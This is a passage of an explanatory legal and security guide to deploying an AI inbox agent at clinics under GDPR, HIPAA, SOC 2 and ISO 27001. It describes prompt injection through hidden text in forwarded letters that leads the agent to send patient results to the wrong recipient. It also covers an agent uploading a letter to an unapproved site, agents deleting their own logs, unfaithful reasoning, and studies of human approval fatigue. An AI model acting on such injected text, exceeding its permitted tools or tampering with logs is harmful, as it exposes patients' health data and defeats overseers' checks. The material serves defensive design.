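Under the GDPR, whether a company is a controller or a processor depends mainly on what it does. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) note that a contract can help identify the controller but isn't always decisive. In one of the EDPB's examples, a contract calls a marketing firm a processor, but the firm also uses its client's customer database to develop its own business. The firm becomes a controller for that use and infringes the GDPR. The model provider is a sub-processor as long as it uses Elena's message only to return an answer. If it trained its own models on the clinic's messages against instructions, it would also become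 a controller for that use and infringe the GDPR.

A website's role under data protection law can change from one call to the next, depending on what the agent sends. According to the AEPD, a service that only supplies non-personal information, such as opening hours, has no role if it can't link the request to a user. But if the agent types "thyroid results Elena García" into the same site's search box, the operator receives health data and therefore has a role.

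Dr Ruiz is also a recipient, but not a supplier. A specialist who receives results to treat a patient is normally a separate controller under the GDPR. In the US, a clinic can send PHI to another healthcare provider for treatment without a business associate agreement.

### Contracts and oversight

The Spanish clinic's contract with the vendor has to describe the processing and limit the vendor to documented instructions. It also covers confidentiality, security, help with patients' requests, audits, and deletion or return of the data at the end. The vendor needs the clinic's written authorisation to use sub-processors. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must tell the clinic about changes in advance so that it can object. The vendor must impose the same data protection obligations on each sub-processor, and it remains liable to the clinic if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

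The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) clarified how far down the chain the clinic has to look. The clinic should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. The vendor may propose sub-processors, but the clinic makes the final decision to engage one and remains responsible for checking that it offers sufficient guarantees. The clinic can start from the vendor's information, but it should check more closely where the risk is high, as it is with health data. It doesn't have to routinely ask for every sub-processing contract.

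A clinic with four back-office staff can hardly inspect a model provider, but it can ask the vendor for a one-page list of recipients, with the data each receives, the country and the retention period, and question anything that looks odd. The AEPD also expects the clinic to tell patients about additional recipients and to update its record of processing activities.

Under HIPAA, the US clinic signs a business associate agreement with the vendor, and the vendor signs one with each subcontractor that handles PHI, so the clinic doesn't need its own agreement with the model provider. Each agreement sets out the permitted uses of PHI, requires safeguards and incident reports, and applies the same restrictions to subcontractors further down the chain. Each of these subcontractors is itself a business associate, even a cloud host that stores only encrypted PHI and has no key, and is directly liable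 to HHS for many violations.

In TechTarget's *Key HIPAA compliance considerations for agentic AI tools*, the lawyer Jordan Cohen says one difficulty with AI systems is the number of possible business associates. Health information remains PHI as it moves between them, unless someone properly de-identifies it. Cohen recommends a diagram showing where data come from, where they go and which vendors handle them. The agent's vendor should also check that its agreement with the model provider covers the product and settings the agent uses, since a provider may offer such agreements for only some of its services.

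ISO 27001 covers suppliers in Annex A controls 5.19 to 5.23. Under these controls, the organisation manages supplier risks, puts security requirements into its agreements, extends them to the wider technology supply chain, monitors changes in suppliers' services, and sets rules for acquiring, using and leaving cloud services. A new version of the model is a change in a supplier's service, so the vendor should have a procedure for reviewing it.

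### What a SOC 2 report can leave out

A SOC 2 report can treat a supplier, which it calls a subservice organisation, in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. The supplier has to cooperate, and a large model provider has little reason to let in a small vendor's auditor. Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier's service and the kinds of control the vendor expects the supplier to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls.

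Suppose the vendor's report carves out both the cloud host and the model provider. In the description, the vendor might state that it expects the model provider to delete messages after 30 days, restrict its staff's access to them and announce new model versions. The AICPA calls these expectations complementary subservice organisation controls, and the auditor's opinion is based on the assumption that they work. If the provider instead keeps messages, including Elena's email, for a year on a server that the report doesn't cover, the vendor can still receive a clean opinion.

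The US clinic should therefore ask for the model provider's SOC 2 report and compare it with the vendor's list of what it expects from the provider. The report has to cover the same product and most of the same period. If the vendor expects the provider to delete data after 30 days but the provider's auditor didn't test that control, neither audit covers it. The provider's report may also carve out its cloud host, so the clinic could need a third report.

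None of these reports is likely to show how well the model resists a hostile email. The model provider's commitments typically cover security and availability, not the model's decisions when it handles a clinic's messages. Carving the model provider out of the vendor's audit matters less if ordinary code checks the patient and recipient, because that code runs in the vendor's system, where the vendor's auditor can test it.

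The vendor can't carve out its own duty to manage suppliers. Criterion CC9.2 requires it to assess and manage the risks from vendors and business partners, and the auditor can test whether someone at the vendor reads the model provider's report each year. An omission is more worrying when the description doesn't identify the supplier at all. The vendor decides whether a supplier's controls are necessary to its commitments, though the auditor can challenge that decision. A vendor that has promised customers very little could classify the text-recognition service as an ordinary vendor, and the clinics might never learn that the service receives scans of their letters.

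The report may also leave some controls to the customer, called complementary user entity controls. For the inbox agent, these might require the clinic to close referrals when treatment ends, remove former employees and approve each new tool. If old referrals stay open, the recipient check can fail even though the vendor's software works as the auditor found.

### Why the agent has no role of its own

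The table has no row for the agent because the GDPR places duties on people and organisations, and an agent can't sign a contract, pay a fine or compensate a patient. The ICO warns that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors, but they remain responsible for how they use personal data. They may lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The AEPD treats the agent as one of the means that a controller chooses for processing data, like a database or a mail server.

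In HIPAA's penalty rules, "agent" has the older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. A covered entity can be liable for an employee or business associate acting as its agent. The rules don't make software answerable to HHS.

The AEPD's method for assigning roles starts with the relationship the controller would have with the same outside body if no agent were involved. A health facility that sends treatment costs to a patient's insurer is one controller disclosing data to another, even if an agent sends the data automatically. The facility then has to account for any processing that the technology itself introduces, such as the model provider's handling of the message.

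This method works well when the agent replaces a known step but is harder to apply when it adds an unplanned one.

### A recipient nobody foresaw

Suppose the vendor has given the agent a general web tool so that it can look up opening hours. A patient of the Spanish clinic forwards a hospital letter in a file format that the clinic's tools can't open. The agent searches for a converter, opens a free conversion site, accepts its terms and uploads the letter. The terms allow the site's operator to keep files to improve its product. Nobody at the clinic or the vendor had heard of the operator.

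The purpose hasn't changed, because the agent was still trying to book an appointment for the clinic. The means are harder to assess. According to the EDPB, only the controller may decide the essential means. These include what data to process, for how long, about whom, and who may have access to it. The controller can leave non-essential means, such as the choice of software, to a processor. BDK Advokati's *EDPB Opinion 22/2024*, a law firm's commentary, states that choosing recipients includes choosing processors. The vendor therefore can't treat the choice of converter as a technical detail to settle by itself.

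Whether the vendor has become a controller depends on what the clinic approved.

If the clinic agreed that the agent could use any online service it needed, the clinic made the decision, though carelessly, and remains the controller. It has let health data go to a company it has no contract with, probably in breach of Articles 28 and 32 of the GDPR.

If the contract contained a closed list of recipients, the vendor acted outside its instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that does this and determines its own purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing. But the vendor only failed to restrict a web tool, whereas the marketing firm in the EDPB's example chose to use the database for itself. The vendor is therefore probably still a processor, which a regulator can fine for acting against its instructions and for poor security. The argument for treating it as a controller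 would be much stronger if it had seen such uploads in its logs and left the tool on because customers liked the results.

The contract may also not cover new recipients. The EDPB says a controller must receive a detailed description of a standard service and actively approve it, and that the processor can't later change essential elements without approval. A vendor that added the web tool in a routine update without telling the clinic would have changed an essential element without approval. If the service included the tool from the start and the vendor had described it, the clinic approved it.

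Bristows, a law firm, is less confident that the organisation deploying an agent should carry the main responsibility. It argues that authorities and courts tend to assign control to whoever is best placed to protect people, which will often be the developer, who can change the product for every customer at once. It suggests joint control by developers, deployers and intermediaries as a possible solution, but admits that this partly avoids the question.

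The argument is strong in practice, since the vendor can remove the web tool from 300 clinics in an afternoon, but it is weaker as a reading of the GDPR. Under EDPB guidance, separate decisions that complement each other can create joint control, but the parties must help determine both the purposes and the means. A vendor that only wants its software to work for the clinic has no evident purpose of its own for the hospital letter. Bristows itself notes that the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, not the development of tools.

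The conversion site must also be classified as a controller or a processor. The AEPD would normally treat a service that receives personal data within the clinic's processing as a processor. A site that converts the file and then deletes it fits that description, even though the required contract is missing. Because this site keeps files for its own product, it is a controller for that use. It resembles the taxi firm in an EDPB example, which takes bookings from companies but decides which passenger data to collect and how long to keep them.

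The patient can claim compensation without waiting for the clinic and the vendor to settle their dispute. If both are responsible for the same damage, Article 82 lets the patient recover the full amount from either.

If this happened at the US clinic, the answer under HIPAA would be simpler. Disclosing PHI to the conversion site would be unlawful because the site had no business associate agreement and no other permission covered the disclosure. HHS could pursue the vendor directly, and would also ask whether the clinic's risk analysis had considered the web tool.

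### Keeping the supplier list closed

All four regimes rely on a list of suppliers drawn up before the data move. The clinic authorises sub-processors, the vendor signs business associate agreements, ISO's supplier controls apply to known suppliers, and a SOC 2 description covers named services. A contract might give the clinic 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, but the agent found the conversion site in a few seconds. Bristows makes the same point about privacy notices, the lawful basis and the impact assessment, which an organisation must settle before processing begins. It concludes that agents may need limits on what they can do.

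The AEPD recommends keeping a catalogue of services that records each one's version, reliability and suitable uses, and using it as a whitelist for each kind of processing. The whitelist also blocks calls to services that models sometimes invent. However, approving a general web browser gives the agent access to the entire internet, and an approved service can pass data to a company that isn't on the list.

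The vendor can route the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks any address the clinic hasn't approved. This would have blocked the upload to the conversion site, whatever text the model generated. But the gateway can't monitor what an approved supplier does on its own servers, and in the EchoLeak attack a service at an approved address fetched content from elsewhere.

The vendor can promise in its contract to add no data recipient without the clinic's consent, and to pay for the consequences if it does. This promise covers what happens inside a supplier's systems, which the clinic can't see, though it doesn't prevent an upload. The AEPD notes that contracts for online services often don't fit local law and can change without the customer's agreement. It wants organisations to review these contracts throughout the life of the system, and suggests that an agent could help by watching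 for changed terms.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis under Chapter V of the GDPR. This may be a European Commission decision that the destination's protection is adequate, or the Commission's standard contractual clauses together with an assessment of whether local law undermines them. Remote access can also be a transfer, for example when a supplier's support staff outside the area view data stored in Madrid.

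The EDPB says that if the vendor sends messages to a model provider outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the vendor should prepare the transfer documents and the clinic should assess them. Some contracts let a processor depart from its instructions whenever a "law or binding order of a governmental body" requires it. The EDPB thinks this phrase alone is unlikely to be enough for data that leave the EEA. If adequate safeguards are missing, the AEPD tells organisations to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another. HIPAA has no general ban on sending PHI abroad, but the US clinic should include the location in its risk analysis.

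The gateway can't carry out a transfer assessment while a patient waits, and a server's location doesn't reveal which company controls it or which laws apply. The clinic therefore has to do the legal work before it approves an address, and the gateway can then enforce that decision.

The clinic should start the inbox agent with the approved list and the gateway, and remove its general web tool. A separate program can fetch the laboratory's opening hours every night without sending any patient data. Letters in unknown formats will go to staff. If that happens ten times a week, the clinic can choose a conversion service, sign a contract with it and add it to the list. A general research assistant couldn't work under this restriction, which is a good reason to keep patient data out of it.

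### The Drift theft

Approved suppliers can also be the source of a breach. Companies used Drift, a chat agent, on their websites to answer visitors and pass sales leads to systems such as Salesforce. In 2025, an attacker stole the access tokens that these customers had granted to Drift. Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security firm Mandiant, which found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, between March and June. The attacker then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

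Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. They included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which supply security services, so the theft also exposed information about their customers. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data. On 9 August the attacker also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

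The theft didn't depend on Drift's AI. The attacker didn't have to trick the chat agent, and could have done the same with tokens stolen from a conventional program. A list of approved tools wouldn't have blocked Drift, because its customers had already approved it as a supplier. A gateway on the customers' outgoing traffic wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker called Salesforce directly.

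Okta, an identity company, reported that the attacker tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from specified internet addresses. The clinic can ask for the same restriction on its records system, so that the agent's tokens work only from the vendor's servers. This wouldn't stop someone who had taken over those servers, so the limits of one patient and ten minutes per token still matter.

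## Human approval and automated decisions

When a request fails one of the checks in the clinic's permission table, a member of staff takes over. The law sometimes entitles a patient to a human decision, even if nobody has attacked the agent. The staff member can also act as a security control by noticing a harmful request and stopping it. The clinic may achieve one of these purposes without the other. For example, a doctor might carefully reconsider every refused appointment, as the GDPR can require, while a receptionist approves the one document requested in a hostile letter.

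### When the GDPR requires a person

Of the four regimes, only the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without a person. HIPAA, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have no equivalent of its Article 22, so the US clinic would have to look for such a rule in other laws. Article 22 applies if three conditions hold together:

- *A decision.* The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this word broadly, and it can cover the calculation of a score.
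- *Based solely on automated processing.* Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely passes on the software's output doesn't count.
- *With a legal or similarly significant effect.* Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The guidelines give decisions that affect access to health services as an example of the other kind.

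Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies the same conditions to agents, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The AEPD looks at the decision's effects and at how far a person meaningfully intervenes. Using an autonomous agent doesn't by itself bring a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Bristows lists three exceptions to Article 22: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract with that person, and authorisation by law. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

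The exceptions are much narrower for health data. Under Article 22(4), an organisation can base such a decision on special category data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The healthcare exception in Article 9, which the clinic normally relies on, isn't enough.

### The SCHUFA judgment

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

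The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which means the article protects people even if they have never objected.

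### Three decisions at the clinic

Elena asked to move her appointment, and the agent gave her a slot a week later. Nobody reviewed the new time, so the decision was solely automated. But delaying a routine visit by a week at the patient's request has no significant effect, so Article 22 doesn't apply. It might apply if the agent postponed a cancer follow-up by two months to make room for someone else. The clinic can prevent such cases with ordinary code that lets the agent move only routine appointments, and only when the patient has asked. Under the AEPD's version of the rule of two, which is separate from Article 22, the booking may still need supervision.

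Ranking patients by urgency is harder to classify. Suppose the agent scores every message about symptoms from 1 to 5, and a nurse answers the highest scores first. The nurse decides what to do about each patient, much as the bank decided about the loan. But if the nurse nearly always follows the scores and patients at the bottom wait three days, the score largely determines who gets care first. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another for decisions about contracts, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a clinic's own queue, and the clinic should assume that it would.

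The ranking also uses health data, so the clinic would need explicit consent or a law that allows this use. It is simpler to have a nurse read every message about symptoms within two hours. The score then affects only the order of reading, and a patient with chest pain whom the agent scored too low waits two hours at most. The clinic needs enough nurses to meet that limit on busy days.

Refusing an appointment is the clearest case. If the agent tells a patient that the clinic won't see him because he has missed three visits, it has decided on his access to healthcare without human involvement. The contract exception is a weak basis, since a receptionist could easily make the same decision. Consent would be valid only if the patient could choose to have a person decide instead, without disadvantage. If the refusal depends on the patient's condition, the stricter rule on health data also applies.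 The clinic should not give the agent permission to refuse appointments, and should have it pass these requests to staff. It should also check for disguised refusals, such as the agent repeatedly telling patients with poor attendance records that no slots are available.

### Proposed changes in the EU and the new UK rule

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

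The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has resisted this change. In April, its presidency circulated a compromise that kept the prohibition, with an explanatory note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use, because an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The May draft, Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), includes the same clarification. This change to the exception would strengthen the clinic's case for an automated refusal based on missed visits, but it doesn't address the stricter rule on health data.

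None of this is law. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position. Parliament's internal talks have stopped because of a split in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. As of December 2026, the Spanish clinic must therefore comply with the original Article 22.

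The UK has already changed its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Bristows, the prohibition now covers only decisions that use special category data, though people can still challenge any solely automated decision and obtain human review. A British hotel could therefore let an agent turn down a booking. A clinic gains much less, because most of its patient data is health data, which is special category data. Bristows adds that customers often volunteer special category data, so even the hotel's agent might use some.

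### Rules written for employees

The other regimes also rely on people, but as a security measure rather than a right. ISO 27001's Annex A control 5.3 requires organisations to separate conflicting duties. Under SOC 2 criterion CC6.3, companies should consider segregation of duties when they grant access, and a point of focus under CC5.1 suggests alternative controls where separation isn't practical. Typically, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. Fraud then requires two people to cooperate, and both could lose their jobs.

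A second agent that approves the first one's requests doesn't provide the same protection as a human approver. If both run on the same model, a passage that misleads one may well mislead the other, and neither can be fired for a mistake. The second agent can still be useful as a filter, but the clinic shouldn't record it as an independent approver.

Separating permissions does work for agents. The inbox agent can send a document only to a recipient with an open referral. If it could also open referrals, a hostile letter could make it open one for the attacker and send them the results, and the recipient check would pass, so only staff should open referrals. Marta also shouldn't approve requests from an agent that works under her login, because the log would show her both making and approving each request.

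HIPAA requires the US clinic to train its workforce in its privacy and security procedures and to sanction members who break them. The workforce consists of people under the clinic's direct control, including volunteers and trainees, so the agent isn't part of it. The clinic can withdraw the agent's permissions, but this isn't directly equivalent to a sanction, because warnings and penalties won't deter the agent. Adding a paragraph to its instructions isn't a substitute for training either. After a mistake, the vendor has to change the code, the instructions or the model, and then test the agent again.

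Training and sanctions still apply to the staff who supervise the agent. They need to learn that a letter can contain instructions they can't see, and that the agent's explanation of a request may repeat an attacker's story. The AEPD wants supervisors to have authority, expertise, adequate resources and clear ways to raise problems, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It warns that poorly managed oversight may discourage people from reporting incidents. Disciplining a clinic receptionist for missing one bad request among thousands could have that effect, especially if few people would have noticed the request.

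### How well people catch harmful requests

The most detailed measurements come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users tired of these requests and stopped paying close attention to them. An earlier Anthropic figure showed that users approved 93 per cent of requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* took this as evidence that human approval wasn't working as designed. By August 2026 the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

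A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

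Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that examines each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

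These results may understate how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers had no patients or colleagues to protect, and a programmer might take more care with a real project. A receptionist who sees a psychiatrist's name next to a blood test may notice a problem more easily than a tester reading a line of code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work for longer. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a good attacker would make a request look routine.

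Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the automatic check missed 12 per cent of synthetic attacks at first and 7 per cent after improvements.

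People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to consider. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot an attack in one, because many of the rejections were probably about taste or efficiency rather than safety.

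Reviewers at the clinic would also get very little practice at spotting harmful requests. If one document request in 10,000 were harmful, a receptionist who approved 40 a day would see about one a year. A reliable agent makes this worse, because every correct request gives staff another reason to trust the next. According to Mondaq, the AEPD lists this automation bias among the threats from agents and also warns of an "illusion of reliability", in which people rely on a seemingly consistent agent without understanding how it behaves.

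### Choosing what staff approve

The clinic has three main options for the US version of the inbox agent. The figures below are based on the assumption that one in ten messages is a document request and one in ten documents fails an automatic check.

| Design | Requests for approval a day | Staff time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every tool call | 1,600 | Almost 7 hours, at 15 seconds each | Staff stop reading |
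| Approve every outgoing document | 40 | 40 minutes, at one minute each | Harmful requests are rare and look routine |
| Set automatic limits and approve exceptions | 4 | 12 minutes, at three minutes each | Nobody sees a harmful request that passes the checks |

Requiring human approval for every tool call is the worst option, because reviewers miss important requests among routine calendar searches. A call can also be hard to judge on its own, since a search for a patient's record looks the same whether the patient or an attacker prompted it.

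Staff make fewer and more meaningful decisions when they approve only actions that are irreversible or affect something outside the clinic. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly describes an engineer who leaves all his own coding to the automatic check, but reads each review himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

Automatic limits aren't affected by fatigue, and they let staff spend longer on the few requests that reach them. Claude Code combines limits with human approval, returning to manual approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do one of these has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. The clinic could similarly send a whole message to staff after three failed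 checks on it, and require anyone who needs to export records to do so without the agent.

The system also needs a rule for when nobody is available. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that when Claude Code runs unattended in manual mode, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance. The clinic's agent should likewise hold a document request that arrives at 2 a.m. until the morning. If it went ahead whenever no one answered within an hour, attackers would have a reason to send requests at night.

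Automatic limits, with staff approving exceptions, suit the US clinic best. Staff could also approve any document that contains psychiatric or HIV records, where a mistake would be especially harmful. At the Spanish clinic, staff will probably have to confirm appointments and ordinary documents too. It should keep the automatic limits and put documents in a separate queue, so that staff don't approve them as quickly as routine bookings.

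The approval screen should show the patient's original message, the document and the recipient's referral. If it shows only the agent's summary, such as "Patient requests results for her specialist", the reviewer cannot tell that the request came from hidden text in a letter. The program should also make hidden text visible.

### Evidence that review was real

Suppose the clinic requires a staff member to approve every exception. An auditor samples 25 approvals and finds a name, a time and the word "approved" for each. The control passes the test, but the records would look the same if the receptionist had clicked the button without reading anything.

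The best evidence is a record of harmful requests that the clinic planted itself. As in Anthropic's study, the system must block these requests even if someone approves them, and they should use invented patients. If staff catch 18 of 20 in a quarter, the clinic knows they usually read the requests, although with so few tests the true catch rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If they catch three, the control isn't working, however complete the log is. The tests also give reviewers practice, because real attacks are too rare to provide it.

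Approval times can support this evidence, since a reviewer who approves a four-page letter in two seconds has not read it. The number of requests each person handled per hour also shows whether they had time to read. Rejections and corrections, with a short reason for each, show that reviewers use their authority, but a target for rejections would only encourage staff to refuse harmless requests. For Article 22, the clinic should be able to produce cases in which a reviewer looked at the patient's own account and changed the outcome. If the nurse has followed the agent's urgency scores 2,000 times in a row, the clinic will struggle to argue that a person made those decisions.

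The vendor's SOC 2 report is unlikely to contain any of this, because the clinic's own staff carry out the approvals. The clinic has to run the tests itself, and the results are personal data about its employees. It should tell staff in advance that it plants test requests, and respond to poor results first by reducing their workload or improving the screen.

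## Keeping records of an agent's actions and reporting breaches

Suppose Elena phones the Spanish clinic because a psychiatrist she stopped seeing two years ago has received her blood results. The clinic has to find out who or what sent them, why, and whether the same thing has happened to other patients. It can do this only with records it was keeping before she called, and it may have just three days to report what happened.

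### What the regimes require

| Regime | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(b) and 164.308(a)(1) | Record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI, and review the records regularly | Which events to record, and how long to keep them |
| ISO 27001, Annex A 8.15 and 8.16 | Produce, store, protect and analyse logs; monitor systems for anomalous behaviour | Which events are relevant, and what counts as anomalous |
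| SOC 2, CC7.1 to CC7.5 | Detect vulnerabilities and anomalies, evaluate them, respond to incidents and recover | Which anomalies threaten the company's objectives |
| GDPR, Articles 5(2), 30 and 33(5) | Be able to show compliance, keep a record of processing activities, and document every personal data breach | Whether and how to log individual actions |

eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of the US government's online text of the rule, states HIPAA's logging duty in a single sentence. The section applies to both covered entities and business associates, so the US clinic and the vendor each need logs of their own systems. HIPAA requires organisations to keep their policies and other required documentation for six years, and many keep logs for the same period to be safe.

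The GDPR's record of processing activities is an inventory of purposes, types of data, recipients and deletion periods, not a log of individual actions. The clinic's entry for the inbox agent could stay the same all year even if the agent makes 400,000 tool calls. The clinic also needs a log of each action, because without one it would struggle to show that Elena's results went to the right doctor.

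Security teams usually look for signs like a login from an unfamiliar country, but a hijacked agent logs in from the usual server at the usual time. The clinic can learn more by monitoring how many records the agent opens per message, how many documents the recipient check stops, and which addresses receive a document for the first time.

### Why an access log is not enough

If the agent works under Marta's login, the records system might log that Marta opened Elena's record at 09:14 and sent document 5521 at 09:19. Marta may have sent it herself. The agent may have sent it because Elena asked, or because a forwarded letter contained hidden instructions. The log entry is the same in all three cases, but the first calls for a talk with Marta, the second for no action and the third for a breach report. Marta could also face questions about a letter she never opened.

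Giving the agent its own identity rules out Marta but doesn't distinguish a real request from a planted one. The access log begins when a request reaches the records system, after the model has processed the text that led to it. An investigator can find out what triggers a request in conventional software by reading the code. For an agent, the investigator also needs the text the model received, which the surrounding program discards unless it is configured to save it.

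### A record of one action

A sufficient record connects the request, the material the agent read, the action and the result. The record for the document Elena did ask for, her blood results for Dr Ruiz, could look like this.

| Part of the record | Example | What the clinic can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Message 88213, received at 09:14 from the address in Elena's file | Whether a patient or a stranger started the task |
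| What the agent read | The message, the list of reports and Dr Ruiz's referral, each with its version | Which texts could have influenced the request |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, instructions version 41, tool list version 12 | Whether a recent change could explain the behaviour |
| Tool call | Send report 5521 to Dr Ruiz's address | What the model requested, in full |
| Permission used | Token for Elena's record, valid until 09:24; recipient check passed on referral 310 | Which rule allowed the action |
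| Approval | Marta at 09:19, with the message, report and referral on screen | Who approved it, and what that person could see |
| Result | Mail server accepted the document at 09:19 | Whether the data left the clinic |

In the psychiatrist's case, such a record would show that Elena asked only for an appointment in her message, and that the agent read a hospital letter just before requesting the document. An investigator would know within minutes to look at the letter.

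The version numbers are useful only if the vendor keeps the old versions. If it overwrites the instructions every month, nobody can look up what version 41 said a year later. The vendor should also record the provider's exact version identifier for the model, because a provider can put a new model behind the same product name.

Commercial monitoring tools already collect part of this. They record each call to a model in a trace. According to *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026), a typical trace includes the model, the agent that called it, the searches that came before, and whether the tool removed personal details from the stored text. The paper's list doesn't include the permission used or a person's approval, so the vendor would have to add both. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a longer record, called decision–action lineage, that runs from the source data to the effect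 of the action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The inbox agent works alone, but the vendor will need the handoff entries if it adds a second agent.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

An agent's explanation of why it did something may not be the actual cause, though it is easy to record it as the cause in an incident report. Many models generate reasoning before they act, and anyone can ask an agent for an explanation afterwards.

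An explanation given afterwards is especially weak because the model has no separate memory of what produced its earlier output. It processes the conversation text again and generates an account that fits. That text includes the hostile letter, so if the letter described the transfer as routine clinic business, the explanation may too.

Reasoning generated before the action is better evidence but often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an investigator can't rule out a letter's influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it, though a mention is a good lead.

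Repeating the task with invented patient data and no real recipients is more reliable. If the agent requests the document in 45 of 50 runs with the letter and in none without it, the letter is almost certainly the cause. The test requires the original text and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can edit its own log might follow instructions in an attacker's text to delete the evidence of the attack. It could also delete the evidence by accident, for instance while clearing space on a full disk. ISO 27002 advises that users, including those with privileged access, should not be able to delete or switch off logs of their own activity, and the same rule works for agents.

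The surrounding program, not the model, should therefore write each entry. It should send the entry to a separate store through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent should have no tool that can reach that store. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's content. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the vendor should send the latest fingerprint to the clinic each day.

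The vendor also has an interest in what the log shows, since an incident may be its fault. The clinic can compare the vendor's log with the logs from its own records system and mail server. If the vendor's log lists 40 outgoing documents and the mail server's lists 43, someone needs to find out why three are missing from the vendor's log.

Logs can also carry an attack. If the program stores a hostile letter that contains hidden instructions, any AI assistant that staff use to search the log may follow them. That assistant should not be able to send data out.

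### How much text to keep

A log with the full text of every model call would contain many copies of much of the clinic's patient data. It would be cheap to store, but it would also be an attractive target for theft. Staff who have no access to psychiatric records might be able to read them in the log. Bandara and colleagues note that logging a model's inputs on an outside monitoring platform creates a data minimisation problem under the GDPR. The clinic must also approve the platform as another supplier, and the vendor must put it under contract.

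Bandara and colleagues' own design checks only settings and similar metadata, and never collects prompts. The metadata can show that logging is switched on, but not why Elena's results went to a psychiatrist.

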